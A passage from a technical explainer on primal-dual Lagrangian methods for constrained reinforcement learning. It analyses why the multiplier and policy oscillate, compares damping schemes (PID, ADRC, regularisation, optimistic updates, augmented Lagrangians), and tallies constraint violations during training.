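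For these step sizes, the formula gives a period of about 46 iterations for small swings, and each swing is about half as large again as the one before. A run that begins far from the optimum has much longer cycles. If the agent starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 0, repeating the two updates by hand gives a cycle of 168 iterations:

| Iterations | λ | p | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | rises from 0 to about 1 | above 0.3 | Risk still pays, so the policy becomes riskier |
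| 24–48 | rises from about 1 to 2.1 | above 0.3 | The policy retreats from risk, but cost is still over the limit |
| 49–107 | falls from 2.1 to about 1 | below 0.3 | There is slack, but the policy becomes even safer |
| 108–167 | falls from about 1 to 0 | below 0.3 | Risk pays again, and the policy slowly returns to it |

The safe phase of the cycle lasts more than twice as long as the risky phase because λ falls by at most 0.3β per iteration but can rise by up to 0.7β. Over the cycle, p averages about 0.29, slightly below the limit because λ's floor at zero discards some of the slack.

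Near iteration 108, the probability of the risky action is below 10⁻²⁰. The calculation assumes that the agent receives exact values for both actions. An agent that learned only from actions it had tried would almost never sample the risky one then, so it could remain too cautious for much longer.

Lu and colleagues found that NPG-PD's policies oscillated on this task. Their own regularised method reached the optimum on the same problem, so the task itself isn't the obstacle.

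Ding and colleagues ran NPG-PD on a larger task with randomly generated transitions and γ = 0.9. Rewards were between 0 and 1. The constraint required a second signal, with values between −1 and 1, to have an expected discounted total of at least 0. The linear program gave a best possible return of 8.16. With both step sizes set to 0.1, NPG-PD oscillated, and its last policy broke the constraint.

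This result comes from one task and one random seed, and the final policy depends on when training stops. Stopping at another point in the cycle might have produced a policy that met the constraint but earned too little reward. The result does show that the oscillation can occur in tasks with more than one state.

In another experiment, they ran a regularised version of NPG-PD with the regularisation set so low that it behaved much like the plain method, and it oscillated too. When they reduced both step sizes from 0.1 to 0.01, the oscillation became less frequent and learning slowed down. The small-swing formula also gives slower oscillation for the two-action task, where dividing both α and β by ten makes the period ten times longer.

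### What the convergence proofs cover

These runs don't contradict the convergence proofs for primal-dual methods. Most of those proofs concern the average over all the policies from training, whereas a designer normally deploys the last iterate, the policy held when training stops.

The update for λ keeps the average cost from exceeding the limit by much. λ starts at 0 and is always at least β times the total excess cost so far, so after T iterations the average excess is at most λ/(βT). In the two-action run, λ never goes much above 2.1. With β = 2/√T, the average cost therefore exceeds the limit by at most about 1/√T, whatever the individual policies do. After 1,000 iterations, this bound is roughly 0.03.

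A longer run doesn't improve the individual policies. It uses a smaller β, so λ takes longer to change direction and the policy has more time to drift towards an extreme. With T = 100,000, each cycle would last about 1,500 iterations. λ would still swing between 0 and about 2, and the policy would get even closer to "always" and "never" at its extremes. The average improves only because the run contains more complete cycles.

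The proofs differ in what they average. According to Ding and colleagues, the guarantees for NPG-PD concern the average return and cost over training. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* instead proves convergence for a mixture policy. Lu and colleagues point out that a mixture, which picks one of the past policies at random, meets the constraint only on average, so the policy it picks may violate the constraint badly.

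In the worked cycle, 49 of the 168 policies exceed the limit, most of them with a cost close to 1. If the designer draws a new policy for every run of the task, the risky action comes up about 29% of the time, as intended. But if the designer draws one policy and uses it permanently, there is a 29% chance that the system will exceed the limit for as long as it operates.

### Why a slower multiplier does not settle the policy

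Other proofs assume two-timescale updating, in which λ changes far more slowly than the policy, so the policy can get close to a best response before λ changes much. Some methods do this with step sizes that shrink at different rates, and others run many policy updates for each update of λ.

This works well when λ* has only one best response. In the two-action task, however, every policy ties at λ*, and slowing λ down makes the policy swing more widely. Suppose λ is off by δ when p = 0.3. By the time λ passes 1, all of αδ²/2 has moved into the second term of H, so the bracket in that term has risen by αδ²/(2β). The smaller β is relative to α, the further x has to move. As β/α approaches 0, the agent behaves like the one that responds at once and jumps between 0 and 1.

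Ding and colleagues raise two further objections. Many of the classical two-timescale results are asymptotic, meaning they describe behavior after unlimited training, so they allow slow convergence and large oscillations in any finite run. Two-timescale methods are also hard to tune because they are sensitive to their settings.

Ding and colleagues tested three methods that use an inner loop of policy updates, on the same random task as before. Each method updated λ 53 times, with 20 policy updates each time, for a total of 1,060 policy updates. All three used regularisation, which should make the best response unique, but oscillation still appeared. Ding and colleagues suggest that 20 policy updates may not have been enough to estimate the correct change in λ. If so, the designer has to choose between a long inner loop, which takes more computation, and a short one, which brings the delay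 back.

### Friction, and why these tasks have so little

The analogy with a pendulum is an old one. In 1987, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied how a neural network could minimise a function f(x) while satisfying a constraint g(x) = 0. Their basic method moves x downhill on f + λg while λ increases at the rate g, which is the continuous form of a primal-dual method. They combined the two rules into one equation:

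x″ + Ax′ + g∇g = 0

This equation describes a mass on a spring. The term g∇g pulls x back towards the constraint, and the matrix A, which is the curvature of f plus λ times the curvature of g, acts as friction. If x stays bounded and A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the oscillations die out and the system settles on the constraint.

In terms of p, the two-action task has f = −p and g = p − 0.3. Both are linear, so A = 0 and the equation becomes p″ = −(p − 0.3). Until p reaches 0 or 1, it oscillates without damping. Platt and Barr's basic method also produced undamped oscillations in a decoding problem with a linear objective. They removed the oscillations by adding a quadratic penalty, which supplies the missing curvature.

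They also found that even with friction, strengthening the constraint too much causes damped oscillation, and strengthening it further makes the oscillation faster and convergence slower. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* reports this effect in hardware. When the designer increased the constraint forces in a circuit, its voltage oscillated around the target before settling.

Finite CMDPs are prone to oscillation because their return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. They can still have some damping, and a distance that Ding and colleagues use in their proofs shows where it comes from. The distance adds (λ − λ*)²/2 to a measure of how far the current action probabilities are from the optimal ones, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state. In the two-action task with equal step sizes, this distance equals H divided by the step size, apart from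 a constant.

For NPG-PD with both step sizes equal to η, in continuous time and with an optimal policy that uses the whole limit, the distance changes at the rate

−η [R(π*) − L(π, λ*)]

The bracket measures how far the current policy π falls short of the best penalised return at the optimal multiplier. It is never negative, so the distance never grows. While the agent still takes actions that are clearly bad at that multiplier, the bracket is positive and the oscillation shrinks.

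As the agent learns to avoid those actions, the friction fades. If only one policy is optimal at λ*, the friction lasts until the agent reaches that policy. If several policies tie, the bracket can fall to zero while the agent is still switching between them. In the two-action task, the bracket is zero from the start because every policy has the same penalised return at λ = 1. The ties that prevent a fixed weight from singling out the optimal policy therefore remove the friction that would make a changing weight settle.

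### A separate multiplier for every state

When a safety requirement applies to each state separately instead of to the average over a whole run, each state needs its own multiplier. A table can hold all the multipliers in a small gridworld, but for tasks with continuous states, such as driving, people usually train a neural network to predict the multiplier from the state.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using a network to set a multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse. They say that a multiplier that lags behind the policy is first too low and then too high, and that a network adds further problems because changing one state's multiplier also changes those of other states.

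Let λ(s) be the network's output for state s, and let w be its parameters. The usual update moves w in the direction that raises λ(s) wherever cost is over the limit. For a small step of size η, an excess cost of e(s) in one state changes the multiplier in another state u by approximately

η e(s) × ∇λ(s)·∇λ(u)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w. In a table, the product of the two gradients is 1 when s and u are the same state and 0 otherwise. In a network, it is usually positive for similar states. Suppose it is 1 for a dangerous square and 0.5 between that square and a harmless neighbour. An update that raises the dangerous square's multiplier by 0.07 then also raises the neighbour's by 0.035, even if the agent's cost there is within the limit. When the first multiplier overshoots, the second overshoots with it, and the agent starts to avoid both squares.

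The formula also shows that the network scales the step size by the product of a state's gradient with itself. This product can differ between states, so the same excess cost can move the multiplier a long way in one state and hardly at all in another. The product also changes as the network learns. A step size that works for a single multiplier therefore may not work here.

The third problem that Zhang and colleagues identify is forgetting. As the policy becomes safer, the agent visits dangerous states less often, so they make up a smaller share of the network's training data. Updates for other states can then erase penalties that are still needed. When that happens, the agent returns to the dangerous states and the network has to relearn the penalties. This resembles the slow fall of λ in the two-action task, except that a valid penalty can disappear even when there is no slack in the state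 it applies to.

Zhang and colleagues cite FAC, an earlier method with a multiplier network, as evidence that the problem occurs in practice. FAC's developers acknowledged its training oscillations as a major limitation. That example doesn't separate the effect of the network from the delay that affects every primal-dual method. A designer could test the network's effect directly in a small gridworld by training the same agent once with a table of multipliers and once with a network. Any extra oscillation in the second run would have to come from the network.

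## Update rules that damp the oscillation

In the two-action task, the policy and the multiplier circle the optimum without settling, and the discrete steps of real training push them outwards. Researchers have damped this oscillation in several ways. Some let the multiplier react to the current cost as well as to past costs. Others add terms that make the best response unique, extrapolate each update from the last two, or penalise the square of the excess cost. Each of these methods can make the two-action task settle at or near p = 0.3, but they differ in how strongly they damp the oscillation and in what the designer has to get right for them to work.

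### A multiplier that reacts to the current cost

Under the usual update, λ is a running total of past excess cost, multiplied by the step size. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out the match and noted that a quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used types in engineering:

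λ = max(0, K_P × (C − d) + K_I × (running total of C − d) + K_D × (latest rise in C))

The three weights K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the usual update with step size K_I. The running total cannot fall below zero. The last term is zero when cost falls, so it counters increases in cost without slowing decreases.

The proportional term, K_P(C − d), supplies the friction. Write S for the integral part of λ in the two-action task, with the same step sizes α and β as before:

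λ = S + K_P(p − 0.3),  S′ = β(p − 0.3),  x′ = α(1 − λ)

Near the optimum, p changes by 0.21 for each unit of the log-odds x, so these combine into

x″ + 0.21αK_P x′ + 0.21αβ(x − x*) = 0

Without the middle term, this is the spring equation from the undamped case. The middle term opposes motion in either direction, and it damps large swings too. When S replaces λ in H, which was constant without damping, H changes at the rate −αβK_P(p − 0.3)², so it falls whenever the cost differs from the limit.

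When the cost is above the limit but already falling, the plain multiplier keeps rising until the cost reaches the limit. The proportional term falls with the cost, so the total multiplier starts to fall earlier and the cost doesn't drop as far below the limit.

The system returns to the optimum fastest without overshooting when K_P = 2√(β/(0.21α)). With the step sizes from Lu and colleagues' run, α ≈ 1.39 and β ≈ 0.063, K_P is about 0.93. In a hand calculation of the updates, starting again from p = 0.5 with the multiplier's running total at 0, p climbs to 0.98 around iteration 10, falls to 0.34 by iteration 40, and then approaches 0.3 from above without a second cycle. λ peaks at about 1.27 instead of 2.1.

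No choice of K_P avoids the multiplier's first climb, though. The proportional term is zero at the limit, so the running total must supply the multiplier's full value of 1. If p approaches 0.3 from above, the agent accumulates a total excess cost of 1/β, or about 16, before it settles. The plain method accumulates about 33 in its first surge and then starts accumulating more.

Stooke and colleagues derived the friction more generally by adding the proportional term to Platt and Barr's equation. The friction matrix A becomes A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ, where g is the excess cost. The added term is positive semidefinite and acts along the cost gradient, so it helps damp the oscillation even where A is zero.

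In the two-action task, the derivative term instead acts like extra inertia while the cost is rising, because the first term of the equation becomes (1 + 0.21αK_D)x″. This slows the first climb and reduces the first overshoot, but without a proportional term the later swings stay the same size. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability, although it removed the overshoot on one robot task.

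These update rules add gains to tune, and the right values depend on quantities the designer doesn't know. The 0.21 in the formula is 0.3 × 0.7, so it depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the best K_P would be about 2.0 instead of 0.93. The gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, λ* would also be ten times larger, and the gains would have to scale with it. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence on reward scale by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which tends to keep λ* near 1.

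Noise also limits how large K_P can be. If the agent estimates its cost from ten runs of the task at p = 0.3, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and a K_P of 0.93 passes nearly all of that error into λ. An integral controller with β = 0.063 would pass on less than a tenth of it. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms. They tuned the gains by hand and present this as evidence that the method is easy to use. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the plain multiplier on robot tasks, even after considerable tuning.

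### Tightening the limit gradually

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to try to make the gains easier to choose. ADRC treats everything the controller cannot model, including noise and the changing policy, as a single disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from the cost, and the multiplier then compensates for it.

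The resulting ADRC rule is a PID controller that tracks a moving target r instead of the fixed limit d. The observer gain ω appears in all three PID gains. When r equals d throughout, the ADRC and PID rules are the same, so ADRC mainly adds a way to set the gains and a schedule for the limit.

The schedule starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly towards d. If the cost C₀ is steady at the start, then

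r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. In the two-action task with C₀ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the target is 0.45 after 10 iterations, 0.34 after 30 and 0.31 after 50. The multiplier no longer reacts to the whole gap at once, which avoids a sudden surge. But the designer is deliberately allowing the agent to exceed the real limit early in training. This may be acceptable in a simulator. On a physical system it gives up some of the safety that the constraint was there to provide.

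Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω above which the controller is stable, and argue that this removes the trial and error of PID tuning. But the bound depends on how sharply the unmodelled part of the system responds to the cost and to its rate of change, and on how fast outside disturbances vary, so someone has to estimate these quantities for each task. In simulated tasks where the true optimum is unknown, the method cut the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%.

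### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

Unlike PID and ADRC, regularisation changes the agent's objective. It adds a small bonus for randomness, usually the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), multiplied by a weight τ. The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely.

In the two-action task, the agent now maximises p(1 − λ) plus τ times the entropy. The best response has log-odds

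x = (1 − λ)/τ

so there is exactly one for each λ, and it moves smoothly from risky to safe as λ rises. The policy p = 0.3 is the unique best response at λ = 1 + τ ln(7/3), or 1 + 0.847τ. The tie has gone, and a fixed penalty weight can in principle single out the right policy.

The weight λ has to be very accurate. With τ = 0.01, the correct value is about 1.0085. If λ is 0.01 too low, p is 0.54, and if it is 0.01 too high, p is 0.14. A larger τ makes the policy less sensitive to λ but distorts it more in other parts of a task. If one action is better than the other by 0.05 in some state, the agent picks the worse action less than 1% of the time with τ = 0.01 and 38% of the time with τ = 0.1.

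Entropy also adds friction to gradual learning. The policy update becomes x′ = α(1 − λ − τx), which adds a term ατx′ to the spring equation. For small swings, this term overcomes the outward push of the discrete steps only if τ is greater than 0.21β. With the earlier step sizes the threshold is about 0.013, so the swings would grow at τ = 0.01 and shrink slowly at τ = 0.02. This is probably why Ding and colleagues' run with very low regularisation oscillated.

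Many methods regularise the multiplier as well, by shrinking it a little at every step:

λ ← max(0, (1 − βμ)λ + β(C − d))

The shrinkage damps the oscillation further, but it also shifts the equilibrium. λ stops changing when C − d = μλ, so the final policy exceeds the limit by μλ. The designer can remove this excess by training against a tighter limit. Ding and colleagues prove that if the limit is tightened by a suitable margin, their last iterate satisfies the original constraint.

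The regularised policy gradient primal-dual method, RPG-PD, uses the same weight for both kinds of regularisation and updates the policy and λ together. It also keeps every action's probability at or above a small minimum, which bounds the entropy term's gradient. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) applies similar regularisation to fixed-length tasks that the agent has to learn by exploring. In its experiments, the plain method's individual policies could keep accumulating excess cost at a constant rate, while the regularised method avoided this.

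Lu and colleagues choose a policy step large enough that, in the two-action task, a single update takes the agent to the regularised best response. In longer tasks one update isn't enough, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Their proof relies on λ moving slowly. If the best response changes only a little between updates, the agent stays close to it by taking one step from its previous policy each time. When training ends, the method fixes λ and runs more policy updates, 50 in their tests, to produce the policy for deployment.

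In their run on the two-action task, β, τ and μ were all 0.01. The formulas above give its resting point as p ≈ 0.31, which is 0.01 over the limit, and longer training would not change that. The formulas also imply that if λ starts at 0, the agent takes the risky action almost every time for about 140 iterations, since λ can rise by at most 0.007 per iteration. Raising β to 0.1 would shorten this phase, but the best response is so sensitive to λ that λ would then overshoot at every step and never settle. A smaller τ therefore requires a smaller β, which makes the initial phase longer.

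### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to assuming that the gradient will change by the same amount again. They introduce no bias and need no extra weights. Moskovitz and colleagues built ReLOAD on this idea. In their geometric explanation, the ordinary gradient points along a circle around the optimum, and the correction bends it inwards.

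In the two-action task, the agent now responds to a penalty weight of 2λₜ − λₜ₋₁, which is the current multiplier plus its latest change. That change was β times the excess cost, so the penalty weight includes a proportional term of size β, as it would under PID control with K_P = β. Extrapolating the cost in the multiplier's own update adds a second term of the same size.

For small swings, one of these terms exactly offsets the outward push of the discrete steps, and the other makes the oscillation shrink. If only the multiplier's update is optimistic, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Moskovitz and colleagues prove more generally that, for some problems, no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary player converges. Changing the multiplier's update without also changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm is therefore not enough to guarantee convergence.

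The damping is weak because it depends on the step sizes. With α ≈ 1.39 and β ≈ 0.063, a small swing takes about 75 iterations to halve, compared with about 7 for the slower part of the well-tuned PID response. If the designer divides both step sizes by ten, halving takes about 7,500 iterations.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on a two-state task in which the reward and the cost are the same signal and the agent may collect it at most half the time. This is essentially a repeated version of the two-action task with a limit of 0.5. The ordinary method oscillated and ReLOAD converged. With a neural network instead of a table, ReLOAD still damped the oscillation, but noise in the value estimates kept the policy moving slightly.

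A second test used Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. Each step in the three leftmost columns had a cost of 0.2, with a limit of 1 per episode, so the agent could take at most five such steps. The ordinary agent caught the ball but lingered on the left when its policy was too risky, and ignored balls that fell there when it was too cautious. The ReLOAD agent stayed on the right until the last moment, then crossed over and caught the ball within the limit. The ordinary method's averaged behaviour was also close to optimal, but none of its individual policies both caught the ball and stayed within the limit.

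With neural networks, optimistic updates take extra memory. Each training step uses a different batch of experience, so the difference between the current and previous gradients reflects changes in both the policy and the data. To avoid this, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the current batch. Reusing the old gradient worked almost as well in the two-state task, because any two batches there look alike, but it did much worse on larger tasks.

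The guarantees are also less complete than the experiments suggest. Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence for updates to the occupancy measure but give no specific rate. In their earlier paper on augmented Lagrangians, Lu and colleagues judge that this version takes more computation than solving the linear program. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which updates the policy directly. Ding and colleagues fill part of this gap with an optimistic policy gradient method, OPG-PD. They prove that its error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, but the factor depends on the task and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

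### Penalising the square of the excess

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary one. Ignoring the case of large slack for now, the agent maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (κ/2)(C(π) − d)²

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. An extra unit of cost now has an effective price of λ + κ(C − d), which is PID control with K_P = κ. Stooke and colleagues point out this similarity, and prefer their own version because it leaves the agent's objective unchanged.

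The quadratic term also breaks the tie at λ*. In the two-action task, the best response is

p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/κ

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it is exactly 0.3, with no bias. And it is far less sensitive than the entropy-regularised response: with κ = 10, an error of 0.01 in λ moves p by 0.001, where entropy with τ = 0.01 moved it by about 0.2.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective in a nested loop. The inner loop improves the policy until it nearly solves the problem for the current λ, and the outer loop then adds (κ/2)(C − d) to λ. In the two-action task with κ = 10 and λ = 0, the agent first learns p = 0.4. This raises λ to 0.5, and the next policy is p = 0.35. The excess halves each time, so it is 0.0002 by the tenth policy.

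When the cost is more than λ/κ below the limit, the effective multiplier is zero and the agent only maximises reward. The update then halves λ, however far the cost is below the limit. Without these rules, the quadratic term would penalise the agent for being too safe, and a single very safe policy could reduce λ to zero.

A large κ makes the effective price change sharply with cost, so the policy has to take small steps to avoid overcorrecting. In the two-action task with κ = 10, a policy step α above about 0.95 would make the policy jump back and forth across the optimum. Noise is a worse problem. The ten-run cost estimate from earlier has a standard deviation of 0.14, and an error of that size would shift the price by 1.4, which is more than λ* itself. Lu and colleagues describe the general problem as ill-conditioning.

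The inner problem is also no longer an ordinary MDP, because the reward for an action depends on the current policy's total cost. Planning methods that assume a fixed reward don't apply directly, but policy-gradient methods still work if the agent recalculates the effective multiplier as it learns. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) used an augmented Lagrangian in tasks with a fixed number of steps and solved the inner problem by dynamic programming. Lu and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for large tasks.

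The formulas above square the excess of the average cost. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply the penalty to each action's expected cost instead. They prove that this adds curvature near the limit for smooth problems with continuous actions, and they argue that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged at λ*. In the two-action task, however, it would change the policy. The risky action's expected cost differs from the limit by 0.7 and the safe action's by 0.3, so with κ = 1 and λ = 1 the risky action loses an extra 0.245 and the safe one only 0.045. The agent then strictly prefers the safe action. A penalty on individual actions can therefore discourage randomising even when the best policy requires it.

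A per-state penalty makes more sense when the requirement itself applies to every state. The multiplier-network method from the previous section, which Zhang and colleagues call ALaM, combines a quadratic penalty with supervised training of the network. The penalty responds at once when a state becomes dangerous, which compensates for the multiplier's delay. To train the network, ALaM calculates a target multiplier for each state and fits the network to these targets. If an update to a dangerous square also raises the multiplier of its harmless neighbour, the neighbour's own target lowers it again. The proof of convergence relies on standard assumptions, and the designer still has to choose how the penalty factor grows.

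### What the proved rates mean

Theorists compare these methods by how many policy updates they need to guarantee a last iterate within ε of the best return and within ε of the limit. Lu and colleagues collect the known results for tasks small enough to store in a table:

| Method | Updates needed, up to constants and logarithms | Effect of asking for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, nested loop (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε² | 100 times as many |
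| Regularised, one policy update per multiplier update (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε^3.5 | about 3,200 times as many |
| RPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | 1/ε⁶ | a million times as many |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε⁶ | a million times as many |
| Regularised, fixed number of steps (Müller and colleagues) | 1/ε¹⁰ | ten billion times as many |
| OPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | ln(1/ε), times a task-dependent constant | a fixed number more |
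| ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues) | no rate given | unknown |

The 1/ε^3.5 rate requires a good initial policy, which takes a modest number of extra updates to find. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K. It falls from 3.5 at K = 1 to 2.75 at K = 2 and about 2.4 at K = 3, so most of the benefit of a nested loop comes from its first few steps.

Some of the other proofs, including those for RPG-PD and the augmented Lagrangian, require the agent to have some chance of starting in every state, including, in a safety problem, the states it is supposed to avoid. Lu and colleagues' newer proofs do not need this assumption, which may matter more to a practitioner than the smaller exponent.

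The rates are upper limits on the work needed and give little indication of actual speed. For an error of 0.001, 1/ε^3.5 is about 30 billion, but Lu and colleagues' method satisfied the constraint to within 0.001 in tests that used about a thousand policy updates. A designer can't use the table to predict which method will be fastest on a given task and has to compare them by experiment.

### Tests on two small tasks

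Lu and colleagues ran six methods on their cliff world and on the landmine task, a variant of the standard deep sea treasure problem. In the cliff world, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but the goal and the chasm both give a safety reward of 0, while every other square gives 1. Reward and safety therefore conflict even for an agent that never falls. Without this conflict, the agent could satisfy the safety limit without giving up any reward, and nothing would make it oscillate.

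In the deep-sea task, the agent moves down one row of the grid at each step and chooses only between left and right. It earns a reward of 1 if it keeps moving right and reaches the treasure. The cost limit is 0.01, so the agent must avoid the landmines almost entirely. In both tasks the agent starts in a random state.

Lu and colleagues compared six methods: their own regularised method, their augmented Lagrangian, RPG-PD, ReLOAD, the regularised method of Müller and colleagues, and an earlier nested-loop method by Ying and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' regularised method approached the optimum fastest, with no visible oscillation.

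In a cliff-world comparison from Lu and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian paper, the augmented Lagrangian, RPG-PD and the nested-loop method all converged without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and then converged, as one would expect from weak friction. Müller and colleagues' method never reached the optimal policy.

So the damping works, at least on tasks of this size. But each of these results comes from the best of many training runs. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list:

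| Method | What the search varied | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' regularised method | multiplier step | 4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | policy step | 3 |
| Nested-loop method | entropy weight, multiplier step | 16 |
| ReLOAD | both steps | 25 |
| RPG-PD | entropy weight, both steps | 75 |
| Müller and colleagues' method | entropy weight, both steps | 75 |

For each method, they kept the run with the smallest gap in return among those whose final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001.

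The unequal searches favour the rival methods over their own, since the rivals had more chances to do well. If anything, its search of four runs suggests that it needs less tuning. However, they held both of its regularisation weights at 0.0001, and the count of four excludes any work done to find that value. The convergence proof doesn't cover these settings. For the deep-sea task, it requires a multiplier step of at most about 0.0000002, and the smallest step in the search was 500 times larger.

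A more serious problem is that an agent learning in the real world couldn't choose its settings this way. Measuring the gap in return requires the optimal policy, and a designer who already has that policy doesn't need the agent to learn. Measuring the final violation requires completing every run, including those that oscillate or spend most of their time over the limit. For RPG-PD, that means 75 training runs to obtain one safe policy. The search is reasonable in a simulator, where violations do no harm, but there it shows only that good settings exist. Reporting how many of the 75 combinations converged would better indicate how likely a designer is to find good settings without searching.

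Another result suggests that settings can matter as much as the update rule. Lu and colleagues repeated the cliff-world test with policies that used 60 features instead of a separate entry for each of the 84 state-action pairs. Their augmented Lagrangian converged reliably, while ReLOAD and a version of RPG-PD did poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no last-iterate guarantee, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian.

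Scoring only the final policy also hides large differences in excess cost during training. In the two-action task, the PID multiplier with K_P = 0.93 and the regularised method with β = 0.01 both finish within about 0.01 of the limit. Starting from λ = 0, the PID agent builds up a total excess cost of about 16 before it settles, compared with about 100 for the regularised agent.

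## Constraint violations while the agent is learning

An agent can exceed the cost limit hundreds of times during training even if its final policy is safe. In the two-action task, the excess cost has three possible causes: the multiplier starts too low, the multiplier oscillates, or the agent doesn't yet know which actions incur high costs. Excess cost accumulates at a different rate for each cause, and each needs a different remedy.

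### The climb, the oscillation and ignorance

Suppose λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01, and the agent always adopts the best response to the current λ. Each risky round raises λ by 0.007, so the agent takes the risky action for 143 rounds before λ passes 1. Each round exceeds the limit by 0.7, for a total of about 100. A better policy-learning algorithm would not reduce this total, because λ rises only as excess cost builds up.

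A larger step size shortens this climb, and a high starting value can avoid it. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts λ at 20 in a task where the agent must reach a goal among obstacles. The agent reached the goal and mostly avoided the obstacles. If λ starts above λ*, no best response exceeds the limit, though the agent may be too cautious for a long time. But an untrained agent isn't following a best response, so even a very high multiplier can't prevent violations caused by its first random moves.

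Once λ is near 1, the agent settles into the 30/70 cycle described earlier, with three risky rounds in every ten. The excess then averages 0.21 per round for as long as training continues.

So far the agent has known the reward and cost of each action. An agent that has to learn them can break the limit even without a multiplier. Suppose it knows that the safe action costs nothing and estimates the risky action's cost from experience, with a margin of error of √(2/n) after n tries. Many exploration methods are optimistic. They plan with the most favourable values consistent with the data, so that the agent tries actions it knows little about. An optimistic agent assumes a cost of 1 − √(2/n) and takes the risky action with probability p = 0.3/(1 − √(2/n)), or every time if this exceeds 1 or the assumed cost is not positive. After 50 tries p is 0.375, and after 5,000 it is 0.306.

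The total excess cost from each cause is roughly:

| Cause | First 100 rounds | First 1,000 rounds | First 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb from λ = 0, with η = 0.01 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Oscillation after the climb | 0 | 180 | 2,070 |
| Ignorance of the risky action's cost | 16 | 50 | 156 |

Most of the constraint violation in a short run comes from the multiplier's initial climb, while in a long run most of it comes from the multiplier's oscillation. The agent's incomplete knowledge of the task causes less violation each round as it learns, but the total violation from this cause keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

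### How averages can hide violations

There are two ways to add up violations over K rounds of training, where πₖ is the policy in round k:

signed violation = Σ (C(πₖ) − d)

positive-part violation = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

The signed violation lets slack in one round cancel excess in another, while the positive-part violation counts only the excess. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent with the multiplier has a positive-part violation of about 2,170 but a signed violation of about 100. The signed violation all comes from the climb. A graph of the agent's running average cost would fall smoothly towards the limit and would not show that three policies in ten exceed the limit by 0.7.

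*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* illustrates the difference with three investments and a budget of 0.5 per round. The risky investment earns 1 and costs 0.9, the safe one earns 0.2 and costs 0.1, and the compromise earns 0.6 and costs 0.5. (The paper swaps the risky and safe rewards, which contradicts its own description of the investments.) An investor who always picks the compromise stays within budget. An investor who alternates between risky and safe earns just as much and has a signed violation of zero, but goes 0.4 over budget every second round. If each overrun adds to a debt, it reaches K/5 after K rounds.

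The signed violation is still useful because adding it to Kd gives the total expected cost of training. An agent in the 30/70 cycle therefore takes the risky action exactly as often as an agent that holds p at 0.3. If each policy runs once and only the total harm matters, the cycle does no extra damage. The positive-part violation matters when harm compounds, when each policy runs many times before the next update, or when someone might stop training and keep the current policy.

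Müller and colleagues argue that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall in the previous one. That is true, but the optimal policy in the two-action task also takes the risky action in three runs out of ten, and its positive-part violation is zero. If the risky action were a crash, the mistake would be setting the limit at 0.3. With a limit of 0 and costs that are never negative, no policy can have slack to cancel a violation, so the two sums are equal.

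### What the regret bounds guarantee

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses how fast each kind of violation can grow. The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each and plays one policy per episode. At first it doesn't know the transitions, rewards or costs. The paper also measures regret, the reward the agent misses compared with the best feasible policy. Regret has a signed and a positive-part version too, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible one.

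Their OptCMDP algorithm uses the linear program instead of a multiplier. After each episode it works out which CMDPs are consistent with the data so far, picks the most favourable, and plays that CMDP's optimal policy. It thus has no climb and no oscillation, and its violations come from ignorance alone. With high probability, both its positive-part regret and its positive-part violation grow no faster than

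√(S N H⁴ K)

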